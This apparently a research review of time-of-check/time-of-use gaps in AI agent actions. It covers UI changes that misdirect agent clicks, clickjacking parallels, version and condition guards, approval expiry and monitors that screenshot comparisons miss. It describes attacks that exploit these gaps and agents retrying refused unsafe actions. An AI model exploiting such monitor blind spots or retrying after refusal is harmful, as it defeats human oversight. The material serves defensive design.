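The agents often noticed afterwards that they were in the wrong app, but misunderstood why. In one log, an agent that found itself in Google Photos wrote: "This indicates the previous launch step was not successful." It decided to return to the home screen and reopen the original app, without considering whether its tap had done anything in Google Photos.

This persistence can make matters worse because returning to the original app exposes the agent to the same change again. Qian and colleagues found that restricting an agent to certain apps, a plausible safety rule, made it return more directly. When an agent is in an unexpected app, the monitor should therefore check what the last action did before letting the agent try again.

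### What the rates mean

In all three studies, the researchers timed the changes to fall in the check-use gap. The high rates show what can happen when a target changes then, but they do not measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

The chance that an action misses its target is roughly

*P*(miss) = *P*(target changes during the gap) × *P*(miss, given that the target changes).

The experiments make the first factor, the chance of a change, close to 1 and measure the second, the chance that a change causes a miss. Su and colleagues' figure of 1.2% for ordinary desktop tasks gives some idea of the first. If every such change caused a miss and the changes were independent, a task with 20 targeted actions would have about a 21% chance of at least one miss. The real chance is probably lower, because some changes may leave the right button in place.

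The promotions on eBay and Amazon are a partial exception, since the sites, not the researchers, rotate the banners. All seven agents that click by coordinates failed there. But Jiang and colleagues chose these pages because they change, so the result applies to rotating banners, not to websites in general.

### The same mistake in people

People also click on things that have just changed. Security researchers study this as part of clickjacking, in which a website tricks a person into clicking something they did not mean to. Many clickjacking attacks hide or disguise a button, but some change what is under the pointer after the person has decided to click. In *Clickjacking*, Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues (2012) compare such a switch to a TOCTOU flaw and write that it differs only because it "happens to a human rather than a program".

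In a test with participants recruited online, each person double-clicked a button, and a window asking for access to a Google account appeared under the pointer after the first click. The second click could then land on "Allow Access", and for 43 of 90 people it did. For 31 of the 46 who did not click "Allow Access" in time, the window had taken more than half a second to appear, so many of them seem to have escaped by luck.

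Huang and colleagues then tried several protections. When the button ignored clicks for its first 250 milliseconds on the screen, 2 of 91 people granted access by mistake. With a delay of 500 milliseconds, 1 of 89 did. Another version ignored clicks until the person had moved the pointer out of the window and back in, and none of the 88 people in that group granted access.

Browsers had begun using such delays years earlier. Ruderman (2004), in *Race conditions in security dialogs*, described how a person typing a word could accidentally answer a dialog that opened halfway through, because the word's last letter was also the keyboard shortcut for "Yes". To prevent this, Firefox disabled the button for installing software until three seconds after the dialog appeared. The delay was meant to give users time to react, but some assumed it was there to make them read the warning, and set it to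 zero. Ruderman pointed out that advanced users were the most vulnerable, because they type and double-click faster than they can respond to something unexpected.

An early bug report at Mozilla, the organization behind Firefox, listed a one-second delay among possible fixes, "all of which suck". In Mozilla's 2017 discussion *Add delay before an action can be taken on a persistent notification*, an engineer preferred one second to the half second that Firefox was using for some prompts. The engineer also explained that the delay helps only once the person can see the prompt, so if another window covers the prompt, the delay has to start again when that window goes away.

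Browser makers still treat a missing delay as a security flaw. According to the vulnerability database of Intruder, a security company, Firefox versions before 140 had no delay on the page where users can make an exception to open an unencrypted website. A delay was also one suggested solution in Mozilla's *Tapjacking Permission Using Fullscreen on Android*, a bug report about permission prompts on phones.

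Jiang and colleagues write that people can easily notice and avoid the page changes that mislead agents. That is probably true of an advertisement that appears while someone is reading, but it is less true of a change that happens in the middle of a double-click or is hard to see. In *TapTrap*, Beer, Squarcina and colleagues (2025) tested an attack that uses Android's screen animations to misdirect taps, and all 20 participants failed to notice at least one version of it.

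### Why a short delay does not protect an agent

A delay works for people because they keep looking at the screen. If a dialog appears under the pointer, a person usually notices it within a few hundred milliseconds and can decide not to click. An agent that works from screenshots does not take a new one while it is thinking, so the delay gives it no new information.

A browser's one-second delay would have helped little in Xu's tests, because it blocks a click only if the button appeared less than a second earlier. The fastest action Xu measured came more than three seconds after the screenshot. A button that appeared one second after the screenshot would have started accepting clicks a second later, well before that action.

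A longer delay could cover the whole gap, but some agents take 15 seconds or more, and few people would accept a dialog that ignored input for that long. Making the agent wait before it acts is worse. Qian and colleagues found that delaying the agent's reasoning gave the screen more time to change and made their attack more reliable.

The rule that a person must move the pointer out of the dialog and back in does not transfer well to agents either. A person makes this movement after the dialog appears, so it usually shows that they have noticed the dialog. An agent's software can move the pointer and click in a single command, using coordinates from an old screenshot, so it could satisfy the rule even if the model never received a screenshot showing the dialog.

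The principle in Mozilla's discussion that the user's time to react starts when they can see the prompt still applies to agents. An agent can see the prompt when it receives a screenshot that includes it. A suitable rule would reject any click based on a screenshot taken before the target button appeared. A website cannot enforce this rule alone, because the time of the agent's last screenshot is available to the agent's own software but not to the website.

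### When the button looks the same

Xu's invisible layer is a harder case because whether the click hit its target depends on what counts as the target. The "Place Order" button had the same label, color and position before and after the change, and the two screenshots were identical, but the order went to a different address.

In Xu's test, the click missed the button because the layer received it instead. Even without a layer, a page can misdirect the order by changing only the address to which the form sends its data. The click then hits the button whether the agent finds it by coordinates, by searching for "Place Order", or through a handle attached to it, but the order still goes to the wrong place.

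Jiang and colleagues' definition allows two answers, because a binding can be either an element or a value. One could argue that the agent meant to order from a particular shop, so a form that sends the order elsewhere is a different target. But on this broad reading, almost anything could be part of the target, including the price, the delivery date and the seller's return terms. "The action still hits its target" would then mean "the action is still acceptable", and Reference would no longer be a separate premise.

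It is more useful to define the target as only the object that receives the input, and to treat the form's address as a safety condition. Software can compare the object at check time with the object at use time without understanding the purchase. Checking the address requires more knowledge, because someone has to decide which addresses are acceptable.

On this narrow reading, changing the address leaves Reference intact, but a monitor that receives only screenshots still cannot detect the change because the address does not appear on the screen. The Sight premise fails for this monitor, and a newer screenshot would not help. Xu's safeguard, which compares screenshots, missed the invisible layer almost every time for a similar reason. A monitor that can read the page's code could find the new address, but it would first have to identify the address as important.

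## Which changes make an approved action unsafe

An action can reach exactly the object the agent chose and still do harm, because a price, an approval or a delivery address has changed since the check. The premise of Validity then fails. Cancelling an action whenever anything has changed would protect the premise, but would also block many actions that are still safe. The monitor therefore needs to tell whether an approval is merely stale or the action has become unsafe.

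### Three changes to one snapshot

Zheng and colleagues take their example of the data snapshot further. To promote the snapshot is to mark it as the official copy of a dataset. Besides the passed validation, the agent has read that nobody has promoted the snapshot yet and that policy allows the promotion. The snapshot's record is at version 17. A version is a counter or tag that advances when a piece of state changes. Before the promotion takes effect, another program makes one of three changes:

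- **Invalidating:** a new validation run fails. The record moves to version 18.
- **Condition-preserving:** an audit program updates its own entry in the record. The record moves to version 18, but every safety condition is still true.
- **Irrelevant:** a program writes a telemetry note (a routine measurement) somewhere else. The record stays at version 17.

A guard is the software that makes the last test before a write. One kind compares a global version, a single counter that advances with any change to the system. A narrower guard compares only the version of what the action read, in this case the snapshot's record. A condition guard tests the current record against the safety condition that the snapshot has passed validation, nobody has promoted it, policy allows the promotion and the data are intact.

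| Change before the promotion | Global version | Version of what the action read | Safety condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation fails | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Audit entry changes | Refuses | Refuses | Allows |
| Telemetry note appears | Refuses | Allows | Allows |

All three guards stop the bad promotion, but only the condition guard allows both harmless changes.

Giving every field its own version can't always show whether a change makes an approved action unsafe. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes an £80 refund while its limit is £100, then waits for approval. The refund is still acceptable if the limit falls to £90, but not if it falls to £50. Both changes affect the same number, so even a version for that field alone can't distinguish them. The guard has to compare £80 with the new limit.

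### Sixteen operations on a database

To measure the difference, Zheng and colleagues wrote safety conditions for sixteen operations on computer infrastructure, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file and granting someone a role. Three small open-weight models made 3,456 proposals. The researchers saved these so they could test every guard on the same proposals. They also built the operations on the PostgreSQL database, where each guard's test and the write that follows run as one step.

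The main comparison used scripted proposals instead of the models' own. The researchers inserted another program's change between the agent's read and its write. Each guard handled 3,520 decisions, of which 1,600 had an invalidating change, 1,280 a condition-preserving change, 320 an irrelevant change and 320 no change.

| Guard | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes blocked | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|---|
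| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Global version | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version of what the action read | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Safety condition | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The design of the test determines several of these figures. The 45.5% is the share of decisions with an invalidating change, and the 80% is the share of harmless changes that touched the record. Neither estimates how often such changes happen in practice. The researchers also tried a separate check, in which the software read the record, tested the condition and then wrote. It produced the same 45.5% rate of unsafe writes as no check, because the test always forced the change after the check.

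The safe completions include cases where the guard blocked the agent but the other program left the record in a valid final state. Each of the three guards had 700 such cases. Without them, the agent's own safe writes make up 9.1% of decisions with the global version, 18.2% with the version of what the action read, and 54.5% with the condition guard. The guards rank in the same order, but the condition guard's advantage is larger, since it let through six times as many good actions as the global version.

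The zeros in the unsafe-writes column mainly show that the guards work as designed, because the same team developed both the guards and the program that judged the results.

In a second test, closer to ordinary use, sixteen programs changed records at random times while the agents paused for 0.3 seconds before writing. The guard that checked the version of what the action read caused needless refusals in 4.8% of attempts when 10% of the changes were harmless, and in 45.5% when 70% were harmless. At 70%, the condition guard safely completed 77.8% of attempts, compared with 33.5% for the guard that checked the version of what the action read and 3.5% for the one that checked the global version. Version guards therefore cause the most needless refusals in busy systems where few of the changes matter.

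### Who supplies the version number

A version guard compares the record's current version number with the one from the agent's read. In one simple design, the model includes the number it read in its proposal. If the agent read version 17 and the record has since moved to version 18, the database rejects the write.

Zheng and colleagues replayed the 3,456 saved proposals this way, and 4.9% of decisions ended in an unsafe write. The rate fell to zero when the software itself recorded the number as it served the read.

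The difference arises because a model can write a version number other than the one it was shown, as Phi-4-mini did in 43.7% of its proposals. Suppose it is shown version 17 but writes "18", and a failed validation then moves the record to version 18. The numbers match, so the guard allows the promotion despite the failed validation. A wrong number usually only causes a needless refusal, but counters tend to go up in small steps, so a number that is slightly too high has a fair chance of matching after a change.

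In this replay, Phi-4-mini made unsafe writes in 14.7% of its decisions, and the other two models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma4-8B, made none. In separate tests of larger models, the rate was 0.1% for Gemma4-31B and 1.1% for Qwen3.5-27B. The study did not include the newest proprietary models, which probably copy a number more reliably than Phi-4-mini. But there is little reason to rely on a model for the number, because the software that served the read already has the correct one. A model under an attacker's influence could also supply whatever number lets the write through.

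### Conditions that nobody wrote down

The main objection to condition guards is that they protect only against dangers covered by a written condition. Zheng and colleagues tested this with five dangers that their written conditions did not cover.

| What happens after the agent's read | Condition guard | Both version guards |
|---|---|---|
| The approval for a new role expires | Allows | Refuse |
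| Someone promotes a newer snapshot of the same dataset | Allows | Refuse |
| Another process starts replacing the same password or key | Allows | Refuse |
| A new job starts using the file that the agent is about to delete | Allows | Allow |
| The quota for extra workers runs out | Allows | Allow |

The condition guard let all five dangers through in every trial. The version guards stopped the three that changed the record itself, even though nobody had written a condition for them. They missed the other two because the new job and the quota were in separate tables, and even the "global" version did not count changes to those tables. A version guard does not require anyone to foresee a danger, but someone still has to decide which changes advance the counter.

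The researchers also removed individual conditions from the guard. Without the policy condition, it allowed every write whose permission another program had just revoked. Removing the data integrity condition had no effect, because the check against repeated actions happened to catch the same cases. When they removed that check as well, the guard allowed a quarter of the repeat actions on half-finished operations. Overlapping conditions can therefore make up for a missing one, but only by luck or careful design.

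When only one fact would stop each unsafe action, the share of unsafe actions a guard allows nearly equals the share for which it is missing the link to that fact. Lyu, Ren and colleagues randomly deleted these links. When they deleted them in 1%, 5% and 10% of unsafe cases, their guard allowed 0.95%, 5.05% and 9.97% of unsafe actions.

Some conditions are also hard to test even when they are known. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) contrasts a limit of 10 credits per transfer with a shared budget. Software can check the limit from the request alone, but checking the budget requires accounting for every earlier transfer. If 12 credits remain and two agents each send 8, both transfers are below the limit, but together they exceed the budget.

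The user's condition for the ticket purchase, a price of $600 or less, has a similar weakness. A website could keep the price at $500 and add a $120 fee on a separate line just before the purchase. The user would then pay $620, even though the price still met the condition. A limit on the total would be better, but many users would think of that only after seeing the fee.

### Refusing too much or too little

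How often a version guard refuses valid actions depends on how often the version it compares advances. D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested similar guards on commands to factory controllers. The chance that a version guard refuses a valid action follows the earlier formula for an action meeting a change, 1 − e<sup>−λΔ</sup>, except that λ now counts only the updates that advance the version.

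In their main testbed, the guard compared versions only a few milliseconds apart, but with a global version it still refused 12% of valid commands at 20 updates a second and 64% at 100. Agents have much longer gaps, averaging 6.51 seconds in Xu's desktop data. With that gap, the guard would refuse 99.9% of valid actions even if the global version advanced only once a second.

Each refusal also delays an agent, which has to think again for seconds or minutes. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran pairs of agents on ten workloads chosen to make them conflict. In one arrangement, an agent had to start over whenever the other changed something it had read. These pairs took longer than agents working one after the other and used 1.83 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process).

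Agents read a great deal, which is part of the problem. In one run, an agent first listed all the services in a cluster, so each of the other agent's three repairs counted as a change to something it had read. Only one repair affected its task, but the agent threw away about 32 seconds of work. If an agent reads everything, tracking the version of what it read is almost the same as tracking a global version. The guard could track only the facts that support the action, but someone would first have to identify those facts, which is much the same work as writing the conditions.

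Refusing a stop command can be dangerous. If someone tells a machine to halt, a changed sensor reading is a poor reason to keep it running. D'Agati and colleagues therefore exempt stop commands from every check that could cancel them.

Agents may also repeat an action after it is refused. Zheng and colleagues measured this in 1,839 cases where repeating the action could not be safe. Agents tried again in 48.2% of cases when they were told only that the version had changed and were given a possibly outdated copy of the record. Giving them the current record instead lowered the rate to 26.6%. Also telling them that a condition had failed lowered it to 5.2%, and naming the condition lowered it to 1.6%. A condition guard can provide this explanation, but a version guard can detect only that something changed.

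Designers have to weigh needless refusals against the harm from a missing condition, which is harder to notice. A needless refusal is immediately visible and usually wastes time, but an incomplete condition guard allows the bad action without any warning. For deleting data or sending money, I would accept many needless refusals to avoid one such mistake, especially if the relevant record rarely changes.

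 For a busy record and an action that is easy to undo, a condition guard is the better choice.

A designer can also combine the two. Lyu, Ren and colleagues suggest linking the action to all its inputs when it is unclear which ones matter. A change to an input that has no precise condition then leads to a new plan or a refusal, unless an explicit rule lists that change as harmless. For the snapshot, the developer would write a condition for the validation result and list the audit entry as harmless. If someone promotes a newer snapshot, neither rule covers that change, so the guard refuses. With this design, forgetting a rule causes a needless refusal instead of a bad promotion. Of the five dangers above, it would stop the three that changed the record but miss the two in other tables.

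It also helps if conditions come from the operator as well as the agent. In the factory tests, when an agent's command left out the condition that the production line must be running, the guard released the command after every pause. D'Agati and colleagues let the operator attach mandatory conditions to each type of action, which blocked all of those commands.

CoAgent instead lets the model decide whether a change matters. The software tells an agent what has changed, and the agent keeps or repairs its plan. Pairs of agents using CoAgent finished 1.4 times as fast as agents working in turn and used only 15% more tokens. But in 5 of 100 trials, the agent misjudged whether the change affected its task. The researchers used an inexpensive model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and expect stronger ones to do better. This approach is attractive for work that is easy to repair because a model can recognize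 a danger that nobody listed, but a 5% error rate is too high for payments.

Both this approach and version guards depend on knowing what the agent has read, because software cannot check a file's version if it has no record that the agent relied on that file. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues cite measurements from another system, S-Bus, which reconstructs each agent's reads from its web traffic. On a set of coding tasks, 74% of reads did not appear in that traffic.

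### A conveyor that stops and starts again

Sometimes a state changes and then changes back. In the running example of D'Agati and colleagues, a language-model planner decides to restart a stopped conveyor whose station is waiting. The command is acceptable only if the production line is in "run" mode and the gripper is open. Before the command arrives, an operator pauses the line to clear a jam and then sets it back to "run".

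A condition guard allows the restart because the line is in "run" mode, but a version guard blocks it because the counter has advanced. The state has gone from A to B and back to A, which computer scientists call an A–B–A change.

In the experiments, the researchers paused and resumed the line while a command was waiting. Guards that tested only the condition released all 250 commands, while guards that also compared a version released none. In trials without a pause, the guards that also compared a version released all 125 commands.

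Testing the condition later does not solve the problem, because the condition can change and change back before the test. In another experiment, the controller tested the line's mode at the moment it carried out the command. It never restarted a paused line, but in 285 of 1,000 trials it carried out a command after the operator had paused the line and then resumed it. When the controller compared versions at that moment, it carried out none of these commands.

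The right answer depends on whether the safety condition must hold at one moment or throughout a period. In the notation used earlier, the condition guard requires only that *C*(*a*, *s*<sub>u</sub>) is true when the action takes effect. A stricter rule requires *C*(*a*, *s*<sub>t</sub>) to be true at every time *t* from the check to the effect.

For the ticket, the monitor only needs to check conditions at the moment of purchase. If the price goes from $500 to $700 and back to $500 before the click, the user pays $500 and loses nothing. Refusing the purchase would only give the price time to rise again. The same is true of an item that sells out and comes back into stock, if the item and terms are the same.

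For the conveyor, the stricter rule is safer. The operator may have moved parts while clearing the jam, or may still be standing close to the machine. An operator who sets the line back to "run" may also not expect a command from before the pause. If the command is refused, the planner has to make one new decision, which takes about a second of computing, while a wrong restart could injure someone. Similarly, when a manager withdraws an approval and later grants it again, the second approval may have different terms. In general, an interruption matters if it could have changed something that the condition does not cover, or if it shows that a person has stepped in. D'Agati and colleagues leave the choice of rule to whoever sets the policy for the equipment.

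A guard can follow the stricter rule without bringing back all the needless refusals if it uses a counter that advances only when the condition itself switches between true and false. The researchers tested this with a recording from a hydraulic test rig, in which the pressure changed constantly but never crossed the limit. Checking the version of the data the command had read caused 37% of valid commands to fail at the fastest update rate, while checking the condition's counter caused none to fail.

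| Guard | Pressure changes but stays below the limit | Line pauses and resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Version of what the command read | Refuses | Refuses |
| Safety condition | Allows | Allows |
| Counter for the condition | Allows | Refuses |

This counter still covers only the conditions that someone wrote down. It also requires more computation, because the system must test every affected condition whenever the state changes. With 10,000 registered conditions, the researchers' system could apply only 5 to 11 updates a second, depending on how it stored them.

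Another solution is to make the history part of the condition. The same system records the time of each stop command, and every other command for that machine must have been decided after the latest stop. Without this rule, 238 of 330 restart commands went out after a stop in one version of the test and 245 of 330 in the other, while none did with the rule. The agent also learns exactly why its command failed, which it would not with a general version.

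The value a guard compares must never return to an earlier one. A counter that only goes up meets this requirement unless it resets to zero when the controller restarts, as it did in one of the test programs. A fingerprint of a file's contents does not meet it, because restoring the old contents restores the old fingerprint. Comparing screenshots has the same weakness. If no program records a pause, the pause will not advance any counter, so even the strictest version guard would allow the approved restart.

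## How long an approval stays valid

In *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026) distinguish an approval from an allowance. An approval is a record that a person or an authorized agent accepted an action. An allowance is the software's permission to carry out the action now. In their example, a claims agent at an insurance company may approve payouts below $5,000 without senior review. It approves one at $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The approval was correct and stays on the record, but the new estimate ends the allowance.

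How long an approval stays valid hardly matters when the action runs right after it. It matters more when an action waits in a queue, when a person approves several actions at once, or when one approval covers a whole session. Developers then have to decide what ends the approval. They can set a fixed expiry time, estimate how long the approval will stay valid, limit it to one version of the target, or keep checking it until the work is done.

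### Permission that can end during use

Traditional access control checks a user's rights before use begins and then lets the use continue without further checks. Park and Sandhu (2004), in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, proposed a broader model in which the system can also check during use and withdraw the right partway through. In simplified notation, for a user *u*, an object *o* and a right *r* such as reading or writing:

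allowed(*u*, *o*, *r*) ⇒ before(*u*, *o*, *r*)

stopped(*u*, *o*, *r*) ⇐ not during(*u*, *o*, *r*)

A system may need checks both before and during use. Use can begin only if the first check succeeds, and it stops once a later check fails. For example, the system can verify a user's identity certificate at the start and then keep checking whether it appears on a list of revoked certificates.

Using a permission may change the facts it was based on. If a customer pays by the minute from a prepaid balance, the system has to lower the balance during use, or the customer could overspend it. Similarly, each purchase by an agent with a $100 budget reduces what it may spend on the next. Permissions can also depend on outside conditions, such as the time of day. A day-shift worker's access can end at 4 p.m., even in the middle of a task.

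Usage control suits activities that take time, such as playing a film or working through a long session. A payment takes effect in one step, so it can't be stopped partway through. Usage control is still useful for payments because it allows permission to be withdrawn while an approved payment is waiting to run.

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, applies this idea to agents by giving an agent's overall authority a version number, called an epoch. In one example, a trading order passes its check under epoch 41 and goes into a queue. The system then receives new evidence, such as a market disruption that has taken prices outside the conditions in which the developers tested the agent. It lowers the agent's trading limit, which advances the epoch to 42. The software that submits orders rejects the waiting order, even though nobody edited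 a policy or withdrew the approval. The order now needs a complete new authorization.

The epoch advances only when the agent's authority changes, so ordinary price movements do not cancel every waiting order. But raising the limit also advances it, which cancels orders that are still acceptable. Shajari tested the design with a simulated broker, where it rejected outdated orders. In a real system, the design would work only if the system detected the relevant changes and the last component before the trade enforced the epoch.

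Bhadane and colleagues' system tracks individual facts instead of an overall epoch. It stores every fact behind an approval, including the amount, the evidence, the version of the rules and the approver's authority. If a new event changes one of these facts, the system ends the allowance and decides again. Unrelated events have no effect. Restoring the old value does not restore the allowance, so this design would also have kept the conveyor from restarting after the operator's pause.

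Checking the current rules just before payment would catch the $7,200 claim too, because the amount exceeds the limit. Bhadane and colleagues also describe a case where such a check could miss the problem. A senior underwriter approves insurance for an $8.2 million property after reviewing three exceptions to the company's guidelines, and an inspector then reports a fourth. A check that looks only for a senior underwriter's approval would still pass, even though that approval is no longer valid because it was for a case with three exceptions.

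In a scripted test of 42 cases, 15 approvals later became invalid. The system held back 14 of the 15 approved actions and compensated for the other, which had already taken effect. The comparison system never rechecked approvals, so the test illustrates how the design works but does not show that it is better than other forms of late checking.

### Estimating when an approval will expire

These designs respond to changes that have already happened. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) instead estimate in advance how long an approval will stay valid, which they call its validity horizon. They study programs that adjust themselves while running, such as a network of devices that changes its radio settings when interference grows. A language model evaluates each proposed adjustment, and the network keeps changing while the model responds.

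Suppose that the network may lose at most 10% of its messages (0.10). It currently loses 0.06, and this figure has recently changed by about 0.01 per step, where a step is one round of the control program and takes 0.25 seconds. The calculation runs as follows:

1. The distance to the limit is 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04.
2. At 0.01 per step, the loss would need 0.04 / 0.01 = 4 steps to reach the limit, so the horizon is 4 steps.
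3. The judge's verdict arrives after 2 seconds, which is 2 / 0.25 = 8 steps.
4. Eight steps is longer than the horizon, so the software refuses the adjustment even though the judge approved it.

Let θ be the limit, *z* the current value, *m* = θ − *z* the margin and *v* the recent rate of change. The horizon is *H* = *m*/*v*, and an approval that is *K* steps old is still valid only if *K* ≤ *H*. Its age counts from when the system took its reading, not from when the judge answered. Partial steps round up, so a verdict after 2.1 seconds would count as nine steps old.

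The rate of change is a running average. At each step, the software updates it with

*v*<sub>*t*</sub> = 0.1 |*z*<sub>*t*</sub> − *z*<sub>*t*−1</sub>| + 0.9 *v*<sub>*t*−1</sub>.

The latest change therefore counts for a tenth of the average, and older changes count for less as they age. The software also sets a minimum for *v* and a maximum for the horizon. Otherwise, a value that happened not to change would give an approval that never expired.

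Shraga and colleagues call this method the Freshness-Bounded Shield. It needs no second call to the judge, but it needs a safe fallback for when it refuses an action. Doing nothing may also be dangerous, for instance if the refused action was a repair.

### When the horizon is a guarantee

The horizon is a guarantee if the value can never change by more than a known amount *b* in one step. The total change over *K* steps cannot exceed the sum of the individual changes, so

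|*z*<sub>*t*+*K*</sub> − *z*<sub>*t*</sub>| ≤ |*z*<sub>*t*+1</sub> − *z*<sub>*t*</sub>| + … + |*z*<sub>*t*+*K*</sub> − *z*<sub>*t*+*K*−1</sub>| ≤ *Kb*.

If *Kb* ≤ *m*, then

*z*<sub>*t*+*K*</sub> ≤ *z*<sub>*t*</sub> + *Kb* ≤ *z*<sub>*t*</sub> + *m* = θ,

and the value is still within the limit. The same reasoning holds for every earlier step, so the condition stays true throughout the wait and not only at the end. If the message loss could never change by more than 0.01 per step, an approval at 0.06 would be safe for four steps.

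The true maximum *b* is usually unknown, so the Shield uses the running average *v* instead, and the guarantee no longer holds. A value that stays constant for nine steps and jumps by 0.10 on the tenth changes by an average of 0.01 per step. With a loss of 0.06, the formula would allow four steps, but a single jump could take the loss to 0.16. The average is also slow to reflect a jump. When the loss jumps by 0.05, the average rises only from 0.01 to 0.014.

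The estimate can also be too cautious because it counts movement in both directions. A loss that is falling quickly gets a shorter horizon than a steady loss at the same level, even though the falling loss is moving away from the limit.

The method therefore suits quantities that change gradually. It would work badly for the concert ticket, because a price that had stayed at $500 for an hour would get the longest horizon allowed, even if it were about to jump to $700. It does not apply directly to yes-or-no facts, such as whether a data snapshot has passed validation, because there is no distance to measure. Where developers know a physical maximum rate, such as how fast a pipe can fill a tank, they can use it instead of the average and restore the guarantee.

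### Results in five simulated systems

Shraga and colleagues tested the Shield in five simulators. They kept each proposed action fixed and used a simple rule to judge it twice, once in the state at the check and once in the state eight steps later. They counted an approval as expired if the action was acceptable at the check but not eight steps later.

| Simulator | What the program controls | Expired approvals without the Shield | Expired approvals with the Shield |
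|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaIoT | Radio links in a network of devices | 24.0% | 0% |
| SimTune | Settings of a cloud-computing simulator | 24.7% | 0% |
| mRUBiS | Repairs to an online marketplace | 13.8% | 1.8% |
| Switch | Choice of an image-recognition model | 6.8% | 0% |
| SimDex | Assignment of jobs to computers | 3.4% | 0.6% |

These percentages cover only approvals that were correct when checked and that the method let through, so a method could reach a very low rate by refusing almost everything. In all five simulators, a simpler version that used only the distance to the limit had no expired approvals.

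Shraga and colleagues measured how refusals affected the performance of the DeltaIoT network. Its average score was −960 both without an expiry rule and with the Shield. It fell to −1,050 when the software checked only the distance to the limit, and to −1,200 with a fixed deadline. A fixed deadline may work better in practice, because every approval in the test was eight steps old, so a deadline could not separate safe approvals from unsafe ones. The researchers measured this effect only in DeltaIoT, so the Shield may have refused many useful actions in the other four systems.

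The paper also reports that the rule's verdict changed after eight steps for 5.3% to 48.4% of all proposed actions, depending on the simulator. Some of these actions went from unacceptable to acceptable, so this is not a rate of unsafe approvals. In DeltaIoT the rate was already about 48% after one step and barely changed after that, which suggests that a somewhat faster judge would not have helped much. In mRUBiS it rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight, so speed probably mattered more there.

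Shraga and colleagues separately audited four language models as judges: Qwen2.5 0.5B, Llama 3.2 1B, Claude Haiku and GPT-4o mini. In DeltaIoT, between 11.5% and 36.8% of the actions a judge approved were unacceptable eight steps later. Some may have been unacceptable from the start, so these figures mix the judges' mistakes with expired approvals. They cannot be compared with the 24.0% in the table, where the simple rule approved the actions and made no such mistakes. The researchers have not yet tested the Shield with a model judge, and these four models are much weaker than the best ones available now.

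### Approving one version of a file

Software can check whether a file or database record has changed, so it does not need to estimate. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, show what can happen without this check. They used DSH, a research prototype that runs several agent sessions and queues their actions for approval. One session read a file and asked for permission to change it. While that request waited, a second session got approval for a change and saved a newer version. DSH then released the first session's write, which replaced the newer version with text based on the old one.

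Nobody had withdrawn the first approval. Before writing to the file, the software checked who was acting, which file the action named, what kind of action it was, and whether the permission was still in force. All these checks passed, but the software never compared the file's current revision with the one the first session had read.

Zhang and colleagues planned eight live runs, but only one released an approval that was still in force after the file had changed. That run shows that the overwrite can happen, but not how often it does. They then tested the missing comparison between the approved and current revisions in 300 controlled cases. It blocked all 160 writes whose target had moved to a newer revision, while the original software let them all through. It also allowed all 140 valid writes, including 100 that had received a new approval for the newer revision. The blocked writes are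 expected from such a comparison, but the 100 reapproved writes show that work can continue after a conflict if someone approves the change again.

Tying an approval to a file's revision does not help when somebody withdraws the approval but the file stays the same. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested this with coding agents that fixed a bug and then published the result. After the agent had seen its permission to publish, the owner revoked it. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, all 12 revoked changes were published when the publishing service checked only the state of the code, and none were when it also checked the permission.

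Santos-Grueiro examined 17 fixed security flaws in three released agent products, 13 of them in OpenClaw. In five, an approval stayed in force after something it depended on had changed. For example, after a user approved running a script, the software would still run it even if someone had since rewritten it. An expiry rule would not have prevented the other 12, in which the software did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with hidden arguments.

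### Choosing a fixed expiry time

A fixed expiry time is easy to build but hard to choose well. Zhang and colleagues point out that a short limit rejects approvals from people who review carefully, while a long one leaves time for someone else to edit the file. If relevant changes come once an hour on average, the earlier exposure formula gives an 8% chance of a change within five minutes. Lowering that chance to 1% would require the approval to expire after about 36 seconds, which is too short for many human reviews.

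A short time limit can still be useful after a person has approved an action if one service stores the approvals and another stores the data. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval service issues a permission that covers one exact write, works once and soon expires. The data service can then accept the write without contacting the approval service again. However, if the approval is withdrawn, the permission may still work until it expires.

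A busy system can delay even very short steps long enough for a permission to expire. In a desktop test with 16 simultaneous workers, the typical delay between issuing a permission and using it was 342 milliseconds, so almost no writes succeeded when permissions expired after 100 milliseconds. On cloud machines, where each worker ran in its own process, the delay fell to about 21 milliseconds, and more than 95% of writes to separate records succeeded with the same limit.

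### Approving in batches or hours later

The choice of method matters most for a person who approves several actions together or comes back to a request after lunch.

| Method | Several actions approved together | An action approved hours after the request |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry | Later actions may expire although nothing has changed | The result depends on when the clock starts |
| Estimated horizon | An early action can cause a jump that the estimate for later ones does not include | The approval has almost always expired |
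| Approval for one version | The first write to a file cancels the other approvals for that file | The approval works if the target has not changed |
| Continuous re-authorization | A relevant change stops the remaining actions | The software checks all the recorded conditions again |

It is easy to overlook when a fixed time limit on an approval starts. Suppose an agent reads a bank balance at 9 a.m. and asks to make a transfer, and a person approves it at 3 p.m. If a ten-minute limit starts when the person clicks, the approval counts as valid even though the balance is six hours old. If the limit starts when the agent read the balance, the request expired long before the person saw it. It would be better to read the balance again when the person opens the request.

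Current tools often run an approved action without checking that the approval is still valid. LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, can pause an action until a person approves it. Santos-Grueiro found that version 1.4.4 then runs the action without rereading the approval rules or the outside state. In 23 test runs, the relevant facts changed before the approval came back, and LangChain carried out all 28 writes that no longer had valid permission. An added check refused all 28. The model could not have stopped these writes because LangChain did not call it between the change and the action.

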